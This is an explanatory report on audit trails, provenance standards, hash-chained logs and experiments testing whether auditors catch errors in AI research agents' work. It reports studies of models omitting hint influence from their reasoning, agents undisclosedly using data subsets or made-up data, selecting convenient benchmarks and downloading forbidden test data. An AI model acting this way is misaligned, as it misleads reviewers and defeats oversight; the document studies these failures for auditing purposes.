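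The trace records deserve more trust than the graph built from them. Fixed code produces the records, so they show what the software captured, while the graph's nodes and links are a model's interpretation. For instance, the tracer agent might draw a "supports" link from a table to a claim that the table contradicts. Kim and colleagues therefore call the graph an aid to auditing, not a source of truth, and keep the original records one click away. They have not yet measured whether building the graph twice from the same session gives the same result.

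The record for abstract 4,817 is divided in the same way. The surrounding software can capture the identifier, time, model version, threshold and verdict, while the model writes the criterion, quotation, score and reason. Software can check that the quotation appears in the abstract, as ReviewPilot does, but a person still has to judge whether it justifies the exclusion.

Kim and colleagues offer two non-medical case studies. In one, an agent analysed air-quality data. Its first script failed because a software package was missing, and the graph connected the failure to the repair, the second run and the checks on the results. In the other, an agent added a function to a library of code. It reported a passing test run at the end, while the graph showed the tests of the original design separately from a later test of an unusual case. Both examples make the graph look useful, but there was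 no user trial, so it is unknown whether reviewers find more errors with it or find them faster.

LEDGER, like the provenance graphs that Rasheed and colleagues propose, is better suited to claims than to discarded items. None of its six link types means "rejected", so no path leads from the summary back to abstract 4,817. If the transcript includes the screening agent's calls, the exclusion will be among the trace records, but someone would have to search for it.

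### General standards for provenance and logs

Recording filtering decisions in a shared standard, rather than a format invented by the pipeline's developers, lets other software read the record. Three standards are obvious candidates, but each leaves out some of what needs to be recorded.

W3C PROV is a general model of provenance that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. It describes *entities* (things such as files), *activities* (processes such as a screening run) and *agents* (the people, organisations or software responsible), and it defines standard relations between them. For example, a screening run "used" the 10,000 abstracts, the list of 300 "was generated by" the run, and the run "was associated with" a particular model. PROV can express that the run used abstract 4,817, but it has no standard relation for rejecting an input and no field for the reason. Its term for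 invalidation doesn't fit, because it marks the end of an entity's existence and the abstract still exists. Developers can treat each verdict as an entity and add their own attributes to it, but another hospital's software will not be able to interpret those attributes.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for monitoring software. It records a run as a trace made up of *spans*, each covering one operation, with a start time, an end time and usually a parent span. Its conventions for generative AI add attributes for the model, the agent, the tool and the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Recording prompts and replies is optional because they can be large or sensitive. The conventions have no standard attribute for an eligibility criterion, an exclusion or its reason. The nearest match is an event for evaluation results, which can hold a score and an explanation but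 is meant for grading a model's output. Because each span covers an operation, an agent that screens 50 abstracts in a single call produces one span for all 50 decisions. Many organisations also save money by keeping only a sample of their traces, which would leave gaps in an audit trail.

FHIR, the main modern standard for exchanging health records, has separate formats for data provenance and security logging. A Provenance resource describes how a piece of health data was produced, including by whom or what and from which sources. An AuditEvent is a security log entry that shows who read, created, changed or deleted something, when, and whether the operation succeeded. Both can record the purpose of an activity, such as treatment or research, but neither has a standard field for why an agent judged that a patient did not meet a criterion.

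When an agent in a pipeline that searches patient notes for skin reactions flags a patient, it creates new data that a Provenance resource can point to. If it reads the notes without flagging the patient, there is no new data for the resource to describe. The AuditEvents may show that the agent opened the notes, but recording its decision that the patient had no reaction would need an extension or a separate record.

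### What an agent's reason is evidence of

All three standards allow developers to add a field for the reason. Anyone can check a reason such as "The trial enrolled participants under 18" against the abstract. Readers can also easily take it as an explanation of what made the agent exclude the trial, but they can't confirm that from the abstract.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of this second kind. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and checked whether models that switched to the hinted answer mentioned the hint in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. More detail did not guarantee honesty, since the explanations that left out the hint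 tended to be longer.

A screening agent could likewise drop a trial because the abstract is poorly written or the journal is obscure, and then cite an exclusion criterion that happens to apply. If the agent usually cited the population criterion, a guideline group that counted the stated reasons would wrongly conclude that this criterion caused most exclusions, and might spend time revising it unnecessarily.

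One response is to rely only on observed actions, such as which files the agent opened and which calculations it ran. Kim and colleagues lean this way, citing research on unfaithful explanations as grounds for inspecting what an agent did. Actions can also show that a stated reason is false, as when an agent excludes a paper because "the full text reports no adult results" but, according to the log, never opened the full text. Leaving reasons out also avoids the risk that asking for them changes the verdicts, as happened with the tool for checking open science practices.

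In abstract screening, however, a reviewer can learn very little from the agent's actions, because the agent only receives an abstract and returns a verdict. Without a recorded reason, the librarian who reviews abstract 4,817 would see only "exclude" and a score, and would have to guess which criterion led to the exclusion.

There is also evidence that a model's written reasoning is useful even though it is incomplete. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared automated monitors given a model's reasoning with monitors given only its actions and final outputs. Those given the reasoning were better at detecting misbehaviour, and longer reasoning generally helped them more. The two findings are compatible, because a model's reasoning may omit an influence most of the time and still contain enough, across many cases, to help someone looking for problems.

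Neither experiment closely matches a screening log. Chen and colleagues planted artificial hints and used models from early 2025. Both groups studied the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, while a log usually holds a single sentence written for a reader, which is probably a poorer guide to the decision. The order may also matter. ReviewPilot's screening prompt asks for the reason before the rating, so the reason can influence the rating, which a reason written afterwards could not do. But even a reason written first may have no influence if the model has already decided in hidden reasoning.

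On balance, the case for keeping the model's reasons is stronger, provided that the record labels them as the model's own text and keeps them separate from what the software captured. Reasons take little storage space, and a reviewer can use them to find the passage worth checking. If asking the model for reasons changes its verdicts, the developers should measure accuracy with that request included.

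A reviewer can directly test what drove a decision. To check why the agent dropped abstract 4,817, the librarian could change "16 years and over" to "18 years and over" and run the agent again several times. If it still excludes the trial, age was not the whole explanation. The test requires the original prompt and the same version of the model, and Xue and colleagues warn that models hosted by outside companies may behave differently from one version to the next.

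## How intermediate files are stored and protected

A log entry may refer to an abstract and a prompt without containing either. If the entry for abstract 4,817 refers to version 3 of the prompt but only version 5 is still on file, the librarian can no longer check why the agent dropped the abstract.

### What to save from a run

In the guideline example, a later reviewer would need the following:

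| What to save | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| The 10,000 abstracts as the search returned them | Databases correct and retract records, so the same search may give different results next year |
| The prompts, eligibility criteria and thresholds | The reviewer has to judge each verdict against the instructions in force at the time |
| The versions of the models, tools and software packages | An update to any of them can change a verdict or a calculation |
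| The extraction table and every draft of the summary | Comparing versions shows where a number changed or a caveat disappeared |
| The 9,700 rejected abstracts and their verdicts | Nobody can sample a rejected set that no longer exists |
| The final summary | Clinicians may have received an earlier version than the one now on file |

Storing 10,000 abstracts at about 2 kilobytes each takes only 20 megabytes. Medical scans take up far more space, and storing patient notes raises privacy problems.

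### Why running the pipeline again is not enough

Saving only the code and running it again often works for conventional software, but a language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different verdicts. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 abstracts are so borderline that the agent drops each of them in half of its runs. Two runs would then disagree on about 100 abstracts. If the second run keeps abstract 4,817, the librarian still doesn't know why the first one dropped it.

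Developers can reduce this variation by fixing the seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The outputs of models hosted by outside companies can still vary slightly, and once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside it can run that model again.

Instead of rerunning the pipeline, a reviewer can replay the original run by reading the stored messages, tool calls and results in order. Replay shows what happened and still works when the model is no longer available. Rerunning is useful for checking whether the pipeline tends to repeat a mistake.

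*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research, mostly in computing. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. These figures cover only what developers make public, and some may keep fuller records privately.

### Snapshots, hashes and append-only logs

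Version control software such as Git stores successive snapshots of a set of files, with the author and time of each. A reviewer can compare versions 3 and 5 of a prompt line by line. However, Git saves a snapshot only when someone commits the files, so if an agent rewrites a table five times between two snapshots, Git keeps only the last version.

A checkpoint saves the state of a whole run so the run can resume after a crash. Reviewers can also use checkpoints, for example to restart the guideline pipeline from just after screening, using a lower threshold. But a pipeline that uses checkpoints only for recovery may overwrite each one with the next, so developers have to configure it to keep them.

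File names often cause confusion because "extraction_table_final.csv" may have different contents on Monday and Friday. Developers can avoid this by naming each file after its hash, the kind of fingerprint that Waks and Glocker use to detect changes to a study contract. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one digit in the table produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. A log entry that cites the hash therefore identifies one version of the table, but nobody can use the hash to restore the table if it is deleted.

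An append-only log accepts new entries at the end but does not allow edits to earlier ones. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the company originally kept such a log in the same container (an isolated computing environment) as the agent's control software and working files, so if the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic has since moved the log outside the container, where replacement control software can read it and resume from the last event.

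The separate log also keeps material that the agent drops from its working context. During a long task, the software may replace earlier messages with a summary, and Anthropic notes that the originals can be recovered only if the system has stored them.

Whoever administers the storage may still be able to rewrite an append-only log. A hash chain makes this easier to detect.

### A hash chain with three entries

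Each entry in a hash chain includes the hash of the entry before it. The software calculates the entry's own hash from its content and that previous hash together. Here are three entries from the screening log, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abstract 4,816: keep | GENESIS | 3fa2 |
| 2 | Abstract 4,817: exclude | 3fa2 | 91c7 |
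| 3 | Abstract 4,818: exclude | 91c7 | d05e |

The first entry has no previous hash, so it uses a fixed word instead. A program checks the chain by recalculating every hash, starting with the first entry.

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "keep" to hide the mistake. The new content gives the hash 6b18, which doesn't match the stored 91c7, so the program reports a mismatch at entry 2. If the person also replaces the stored hash with 6b18, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which still lists 91c7 as the previous entry's hash.

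If the person removes entry 2, entry 3 follows entry 1. Entry 3's previous hash is 91c7, but entry 1's hash is 3fa2, so the program again finds a mismatch.

Someone who can write to the whole file can get around the check by rebuilding the chain. After changing entry 2, they copy its new hash, 6b18, into entry 3 and recalculate entry 3's hash, which becomes, say, e4f9, so all the links match again. A computer could do the same for 10,000 entries almost instantly. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because no later entry refers to it.

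The usual defence is to anchor the chain by depositing its latest hash somewhere the log's owner can't change it, such as an external timestamping service. If the guideline group deposited d05e on the evening of the run, neither a rebuilt chain ending in e4f9 nor a shortened one ending in 91c7 would match. Anchoring reveals only changes made after the deposit to entries written before it, so someone could still alter a morning entry that afternoon without being detected.

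Even an anchored chain doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the agent gave a false reason for dropping abstract 4,817, the chain preserves that reason. The chain also doesn't show that the software logged every event, because an exclusion that was never logged leaves no gap in the hashes. Comparing the log with the expected-run list would reveal the missing entry.

### An audit trail for a hospital assistant

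*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses a hash chain in a broader, three-layer design that covers a system's whole history, from the choice of model to the response to incidents. In the capture layer, small pieces of code attached to the training, deployment and monitoring software send a record of each event. The storage layer adds each record to the chain, and the use layer lets auditors verify the chain, filter it and export parts of it.

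People also add records, such as approvals, waivers of a normal safeguard and formal statements that an evaluation is complete. Each record includes the name of the person responsible, the reason and the scope. These records share a timeline with the technical events, so an auditor can see whether a hospital switched on a new version before or after someone approved it.

To show why this is useful, Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant called NoteAssist, which drafts visit summaries and follow-up plans for primary care clinicians. Several months after its introduction, the patient safety office notices a cluster of delayed follow-ups for abnormal test results. In many of these cases, the clinician had used NoteAssist to draft the note.

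The investigators need to know which version and prompt templates were in use at each visit, who approved the wider rollout and how often clinicians accepted drafts with few changes. In many current systems, they would have to piece this together from vendor documents, settings and emails. With the audit trail, they could compare the dates of the delayed follow-ups with those of any template changes. If the delays began a week after a change, that would be a good lead. They would still have to review charts to find the cause, because the trail only shows the order of events.

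Part of NoteAssist's history belongs to the outside vendor that trained it, and the vendor may not want to share its logs. The design lets the vendor publish signed references to its records, along with model versions and file hashes. A hospital auditor can then check that the vendor's history is consistent with the hospital's without seeing the vendor's training data.

Ojewale and colleagues have built part of the design as an open-source Python library. It can log training runs, evaluations, datasets and requests to a running model, and a command-line tool records human decisions. The library has no access controls or encryption and protects the log only with a hash chain. A verifier recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch, but someone with access to the file could rebuild the chain.

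For each request to a running model, the library stores hashes of the request and the response, with an optional short preview. The NoteAssist investigators could use a hash to confirm that a saved draft was genuine, but if nobody had saved the draft, they couldn't tell from the hash whether it had omitted a follow-up scan. The library has no built-in record type for an agent's decision to exclude an item, although developers could add one through its general logger. Ojewale and colleagues leave to later research how auditors use such trails and whether having them changes anyone's behaviour.

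### What commercial systems keep

Some commercial products already keep detailed histories of the files they produce. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) introduced a desktop app in which agents search literature, run analyses and draft manuscripts. Whenever the app saves a file to a project, it creates a new version and leaves the old one unchanged. According to Anthropic, each version comes with the surrounding conversation, a script to reproduce it, a log of the commands run, a list of installed software and the findings of a reviewer agent. If the script and the log disagree, the log is the more reliable record. The reviewer agent compares claims with this record but doesn't rerun the analysis.

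The app clears other working files a few hours after a session ends unless the user asks to keep them. A guideline group could therefore have a well-documented summary but no list of the 9,700 rejected abstracts. If a simple script produced the list, the group could rerun the script, but that wouldn't recreate a model's decisions. The group would need to ask to keep the list during the session, and preferably copy it elsewhere, because deleting a saved file in the app removes every version.

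Agents can also lose material when they summarize their work for each other. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a third-party summary, describes how agents in Anthropic's research system avoid this by writing their outputs to external storage and passing a short reference to the coordinating agent. The coordinator can then open the full output, and so can a reviewer if the file still exists.

A reference to a file is only reliable if the file doesn't change. In Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the agents in a session share one filesystem, so one agent could overwrite a table after another has cited it. Including the file's hash in the reference would make the change detectable, and saving each version separately would preserve the original.

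Organisations on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also retrieve transcripts of their users' sessions. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, these include users' prompts, the model's replies and its tool calls. Transcripts of sessions on users' own computers omit the system prompt (the software's standing instructions to the model), the model's private reasoning, images and PDFs. They also shorten each long text result from a tool to 10,000 bytes, about five abstracts, unless the investigator requests more. An investigator who relied on the transcripts alone could miss most of a batch of 50 abstracts and the full text of every paper the agent read as a PDF.

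In *The Trust and Transparency Problem in Commercial Agentic AI for Healthcare*, Moore (2026) objects that such records show what an agent produced but not how the system works. Customers typically can't fully inspect the system prompts, the rules that decide which model handles a request, or the messages between agents, and the company can change any of these. Moore doubts that another laboratory could reproduce the process six months later, or that an institution could always work out which agent made a decision and what information it had.

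The missing system prompts support this objection, but it applies less strongly to developers who build their own pipelines on a commercial platform. On Anthropic's platform, developers can write their agents' instructions, read each agent's event stream and lock the version of every agent on an approved list. By default, an agent can also create unsaved helpers and write instructions for them during the run, so developers have to change this setting to rely on the list alone. Locking an agent's version also doesn't stop Anthropic from withdrawing the underlying model.

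Moore recommends open-source agent software and locally run models where transparency and reproducibility matter most, and commercial models where their abilities justify depending on a vendor. A hospital that runs a model locally can keep the exact model files and reuse them years later. But it also has to validate and maintain the system, and having the files doesn't explain the model's decisions. A complete record from a commercial system would be more useful for investigating a past decision than a local model whose outputs nobody saved. A commercial system's hidden instructions are harder to preserve because the customer never receives a copy.

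### Protecting patients' privacy

The pipeline that looks for skin reactions reads the notes of many patients who never had one. A complete trace would copy those notes into a log outside the hospital's records system. Anthropic warns that its session transcripts don't mask personal data or passwords, so a log like this can expose more information than the output it documents does.

Privacy rules can also prevent a hospital from using a tool that keeps good records. Claude Science isn't covered by Anthropic's Business Associate Agreement, the type of contract US law generally requires before a company handles identifiable health information for a hospital. Anthropic tells users to keep such information out of the app and doesn't intend the app for clinical or diagnostic use. A hospital therefore can't rely on the app's file history for a pipeline that reads identifiable patient notes.

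One compromise is for the log to store the identifier, version and hash of each patient's note instead of its text, which stays in the records system. An investigator then needs access to both systems. If a clinician has since corrected the note and the hospital didn't keep the old version, the investigator can tell from the hash that the note changed but can't recover what the agent read.

A hash doesn't always hide the information it was made from. There are only about 40,000 possible dates of birth for people under 110, so anyone with the log could hash them all and look for a match. The hospital can prevent this by including a secret key in the calculation, but if it loses the key, investigators can no longer check the hashes.

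Another option is to keep the full text in a separate store that few people can open. Ojewale and colleagues suggest recording access to exported logs as well, so that auditors can see who examined the evidence. Restricting access may delay an investigator, who may need permission from the department under investigation. And if a customer encrypts Anthropic's transcripts with its own key, nobody can retrieve them while that key is disabled.

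Agents' long-term notes need similar care. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* lets developers trace changes to an agent's memory, restore an earlier version or remove content from the history. Removing a patient's details protects the patient, but it may prevent a later investigator from finding out what information the agent had when it made a decision.

Under staged deletion, a hospital deletes the most sensitive material first. If legal retention periods allow, it might delete the notes after one year and the quoted passages after three, and keep the identifiers, verdicts and hashes for ten. The notes should be stored outside the hash chain, with only their hashes in it, because deleting an entry from the chain would look like tampering. After the first year, an investigator could still count the patients the agent rejected under each criterion, but would have only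 the short quoted passages to judge whether the agent was right.

The default periods in commercial systems may be much shorter. Anthropic keeps transcripts of sessions on users' computers for six years by default, but for only 30 days in organisations that have switched on its settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Those organisations can't retrieve Claude Science transcripts at all. For developers who connect to its models directly, Anthropic deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, with some exceptions. In the NoteAssist example, the safety office noticed the problem after several months, when a 30-day log would no longer cover the first delayed follow-ups.

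A hospital could export the records before they expire and keep the full notes longer for a random sample of rejected patients. Investigators could then estimate how often the agent had wrongly rejected someone, but they couldn't check a patient outside the sample.

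## Experiments on finding errors with and without the full record

Keeping a full record takes storage and creates privacy risks, so a hospital needs to know whether reviewers find more errors when they have one. Two research teams have tested this by auditing the same work with different amounts of the record. The work was computational research, not clinical care. Agents classified rows of symbols, sorted stars into types and predicted how mutations affect proteins.

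### Faults in an artificial research task

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both run experiments and write them up, as does Rasheed and colleagues' main example.

Both systems worked on an artificial task, so they couldn't rely on answers from their training data. Each item was a row of coloured shapes that a hidden rule labelled "accept" or "reject". A rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop a method for predicting the labels, test it and write up the results. Luo and colleagues set up a separate experiment for each of four faults.

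One fault is choosing convenient benchmarks, the standard datasets researchers use to compare methods. The systems had to pick four of 20 datasets. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 took 18% of its picks from the easiest of five difficulty levels. That share was 47% when the list also gave the best previous score on each dataset.

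Another error is data leakage, in which a method learns from the data meant for testing it. To test for this, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method that had not learned from them should score no more than about 80% or 70%. They found no sign that either system had used the test data in this way. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 worked on a subset of the supplied data or on data it had made up, and three of those runs reported 100% accuracy. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and mentioned it in neither paper. The AI Scientist v2 also left it out of some of its papers. In the guideline example, the equivalent would be screening 2,000 of the 10,000 abstracts and presenting the result as a review of them all.

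Metric misuse means reporting only the measure that makes a method look good. Luo and colleagues gave Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 two equally valid measures and altered the test data so that one came out lower. Neither system clearly favoured the higher-scoring measure, but their choices were still arbitrary. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist v2 often substituted its own measures.

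The last fault is post hoc selection, or choosing which experiment to report after seeing the test results. Both systems score their candidate experiments and continue with the highest-scoring one. Luo and colleagues assembled sets of five candidates, ranked by their results on the training and validation data (the data developers may use while building a method). They then reversed the test results so that the weakest candidate appeared to do best. This change should not have affected a sound selection step, but Agent Laboratory chose the strongest candidate 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%, and The AI Scientist v2 chose the weakest 49% of the time, up from zero.

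This selection uses the wrong criterion. A medical pipeline would make the same mistake if it ran five analyses of a treatment and forwarded only the one with the largest effect.

### One auditor, with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues then built an auditor from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a separate prompt for each fault. They assembled 200 projects for each fault, half with the fault and half without. The auditor judged them either from the paper alone or from the paper, logs and code. Its overall accuracy was 51.4% with the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74.0% with the full record.

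| Fault | Faulty projects flagged, paper alone | Faulty projects flagged, full record | Sound projects flagged, paper alone | Sound projects flagged, full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Post hoc selection | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 78.3% | 44.3% | 30% |

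Of the four, post hoc selection is the most similar to what a pipeline does when it discards material. The auditor caught it about twice as often with the full record, which let it compare the reported experiment with the unreported ones, but it still missed a third of the cases.

Even with the full record, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. If 100 of 1,000 studies contained a fault, it would flag about 78 of the faulty studies and 270 of the 900 sound ones. A person would have to check every warning, and more than three quarters would be false alarms.

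The gains also varied by fault. The full record raised accuracy by 15 percentage points for convenient benchmarks and 16.5 for post hoc selection, both of which the systems produced by themselves. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand, and accuracy rose by 34.5 points for leakage and 24.5 for metric misuse. To create leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match. An auditor with only the paper had little chance of finding a fault planted in other files. The four faults differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't prove that planting two of them caused the larger gains, but the smaller figures are probably a better guide to ordinary use.

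In the journal version, *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), accuracy rose from 53.7% with the paper alone to 81.5% with the logs and code. This version adds a fifth fault, the undisclosed replacement or subsampling of data, with both natural and inserted examples. It comes from the same team, so it is not an independent replication. Luo and colleagues also warn that their auditor is not general-purpose, since it follows rules written for faults they already had in mind, and that it may miss a new kind of fault or one that left no trace in the logs and code.

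### DiscoveryAgent's checkpoint tree

A log can contain evidence of a fault but be too disorganised for anyone to find it. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that organises its record for auditing from the start. A director agent tests one hypothesis at a time by sending requests to other agents, which write code, analyse data or search the literature. Each request and its result form a *query*, and all the queries about one hypothesis form a *round*.

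The record has the same tree structure, with the run divided into rounds and each round into queries. At every query, the system saves a checkpoint with the agents' conversations, the intermediate results, the report so far and the settings, along with an easy-to-read version. It also commits the code, data and figures to Git and labels each commit with the round and query. An auditor who doubts a claim can find the round and query that produced it and open the code as it stood then.

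Each round also has its own files, which preserve some of what the system discards. If the system or a scientist chose among several hypotheses, the record includes the list of candidates as well as the one chosen. After each round, the system merges the new findings into a long-term memory and condenses them, keeping the versions of the report from before and after this step.

Auditor agents read this tree and answer questions about it. In the read-only setting, they have no tools for editing files or fetching web pages. In a second setting, they can rerun analyses but save their work in a separate folder, so the original record stays intact.

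Queen and colleagues used the tree to repair one of their runs. An auditor agent found that the system had downloaded test data despite an instruction not to, and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5, blocked the data source and restarted from round 6. With only the final report, they would have had to discard the whole run, if they had noticed the problem at all.

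### A test with 25 false claims

To measure how much the record helps, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's final report on a star classification task and used AI to falsify 25 of them. The changes included altering a number, exaggerating an effect, deleting a caveat and describing a validation that never took place. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol then labelled every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

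They scored the auditor with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are really false. Recall is another name for sensitivity, here the share of false claims that the auditor flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An auditor that flags 25 claims, 24 of them correctly, and misses one that it should have flagged has a precision and recall of 96%. Its F1 score is therefore 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

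The auditor's average F1 was 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's record and 0.268 with the report alone. Finding about four of the 25 false claims with no false alarms would give the lower score. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor with only the report must have left most of the false claims unflagged. It may have sensibly answered "uncertain" for some of them, which the scoring counts as a miss.

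Queen and colleagues ran the same test on two other systems. Kosmos, an AI scientist with an online interface, supplied 50 separate bundles of notebooks, transcripts and files. A general coding agent left a single folder in which logs, code, data and figures had piled up. Auditors scored lower on both records than on DiscoveryAgent's, and the gap was wider for auditors running on smaller models. The evidence for the claims they missed was usually present but hard to find:

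| System | False claim | Audits that caught it | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | Data coverage in one colour band was 58.7% (really 44.3%) | 3 of 6 | In a file that the data summary only pointed to |
| Kosmos | The model confused two rare star types 34% of the time (really 43%) | 5 of 9 | In a notebook's output, not the main results table |
| Coding agent | Inflated scores for rare star types | 7 of 9 | In summaries that mixed scores from different model versions |
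| Coding agent | No warning that the same data had served to choose and evaluate the model | 0 of 3 | Scattered across separate experiments |

The deleted warning resembles the missing files and statements that Waks and Glocker's judges overlooked. The auditors had the evidence this time, but no single file contained all of it.

The comparison between systems is weaker than the comparison with and without the record, in which the auditor judged the same claims both times. Queen and colleagues designed one of the systems, DiscoveryAgent, and the false claims differed between systems because each had a different report. They asked AI graders to rate the difficulty of each false claim without telling them which system it came from. DiscoveryAgent kept its advantage among claims of similar difficulty, but the test covers only one task.

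### Eight reviewers with an hour each

Queen and colleagues also tested human reviewers. They generated a paper from an earlier DiscoveryAgent run on protein mutations and inserted 36 errors. They randomly divided eight machine-learning researchers into two groups of four and gave each person an hour to review the paper. Both groups received the paper and the code, and one group also received the checkpoints and an auditor agent that could search them.

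| | Paper and code | Paper, code, checkpoints and auditor agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but it is based on very small counts. An average of 0.25 means that one of the four reviewers found one error and the others found none. If one of them had found two more, the ratio between the groups would have fallen from 14 to below 5. Even the reviewers with the auditor agent found an average of only 3.50 of the 36 errors, less than a tenth.

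The other 19 findings from the group with the auditor agent could be false alarms or real mistakes by DiscoveryAgent. Queen and colleagues counted only matches with the inserted errors. In at least one session, the auditor agent raised a false alarm about a statistical inconsistency and withdrew it after the reviewer pointed to evidence in a figure.

The choice of errors may have favoured the group with the auditor agent. Queen and colleagues removed errors that an AI model had rated easy, because most were obvious changes to the paper. Someone reading without help would have had the best chance of finding these. They also removed some errors that nobody was likely to find in an hour.

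The biggest problem is that one group had both more records and an AI assistant, while the other had only the paper and code and was not allowed to use AI tools. An ordinary coding assistant, without the checkpoints, might have helped the second group find many of the same errors. Separating the two effects would take at least two more groups, one with an AI assistant but only the paper and code, and one with the checkpoints but no assistant.

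The automated test avoids this problem because the same AI did the auditing with and without the record. However, the auditor without the record had no code either. Luo and colleagues also supplied the logs and code together. These comparisons therefore can't show how much a hospital that already keeps its scripts would gain by also keeping the logs.

### Why inserted errors may mislead

Researchers insert errors so that they know exactly what an auditor should find. In their tests, Queen and colleagues changed only the claims and left the record correct, so the auditor could find an error by comparing the two. An agent's own mistake often appears in the code, the logs and the report, so all three are consistent with each other.

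In a study of immune genes, DiscoveryAgent had to identify families of related genes and grouped them by the first letters of their names, so every gene starting with "CD" counted as one family. This made no biological sense and undermined the conclusion of that round. A later audit exposed the mistake, but comparing the report with the code would not have revealed it, because the code did define the families that way.

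Wrong numbers can also be harder to detect when an agent produces them by itself. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine research agents and found that most of the unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the agent's files will accept almost all of these, though it could catch an invented figure such as 58.7%, which may appear nowhere in the record. In the guideline example, the summary might report a 12% fall in deaths when the extraction table lists 12% as the fall in hospital admissions.

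*Beyond fabrication* proposes a checker that traces each number to the result it should describe. When the checker certified a claim, it was usually right. But most of the claims it couldn't certify were also traceable, so a failed check is a reason to look further but doesn't prove an error.

Results with inserted errors also depend heavily on which errors the researchers choose. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and the worst caught 30. By contrast, Luo and colleagues' auditor did little better than chance when given papers alone. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms and says it is unknown how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

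An auditor's instructions can matter as much as the records it receives. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code found 61% of the errors inserted in astrophysics papers when it followed a structured procedure, and 29% when it reviewed the papers freely. If an experiment gave auditors both better instructions and a fuller record, researchers could easily attribute the whole improvement to the record.

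### Checking agents' papers against their files

The best way to avoid these problems is to study errors that agents made on their own. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the Text*, using 188 research projects from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve on the best published machine-learning methods. Nearly half of the projects (92) were unverifiable before any auditor started work, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable.

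Shen and colleagues checked the other 96 projects for mismatches between report and code. They used three AI models to suggest possible mismatches, then verified each one themselves. They found at least one mismatch in each of 28 projects. The most common type, with ten cases, was a method that worked differently from its description. In one project, the report credited an improvement to one statistical technique while the code used another. There were also seven cases of data leakage. These figures cover only the projects that were complete enough to check.

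Shen and colleagues then compared three auditors that ran on the same model. Their own system, ReAgent, lists the claims in a report, links each one to the relevant code and then runs the experiments. They compared it with the coding agent Codex and with an auditor adapted from Luo and colleagues' work. In the comparison of reports with code, the published rates correspond to these counts:

| Auditor | Projects with a mismatch flagged (of 28) | Sound projects flagged (of 68) |
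|---|---|---|
| Adapted from Luo and colleagues | 28 | 66 |
| Codex | 19 | 47 |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 |

The adapted auditor caught every mismatch only because it flagged nearly every project. Luo and colleagues designed the original auditor to look for other faults, so the test was not quite fair, but it does show that an auditor can have the code and still be useless for deciding which projects need attention. ReAgent did much better, with an accuracy of 78%, though clearing every project without checking any of them would have been right 71% of the time.

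Rerunning an experiment is another possible check. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a twelve-week experiment in which agents reviewed each other's studies, and describes the agents as reliable checkers when they run the code. However, running the code can miss a mismatch between the code and the report. Shen and colleagues could reproduce the reported numbers in 33 projects, but in eight of these the report didn't match the code. ReAgent found seven of the eight by comparing the two. Similarly, a rerun of the guideline pipeline could return the same 300 abstracts even though the agent had applied a different age limit from the one in the published methods.

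A failed rerun can be just as misleading. In one project, ReAgent obtained a score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24. It couldn't run the full procedure because the file that should have held the trained model contained a web page. ReAgent labelled the result "blocked" rather than "mismatched" because the reported score might have been correct. Finishing the check would have required a stored copy of the model.

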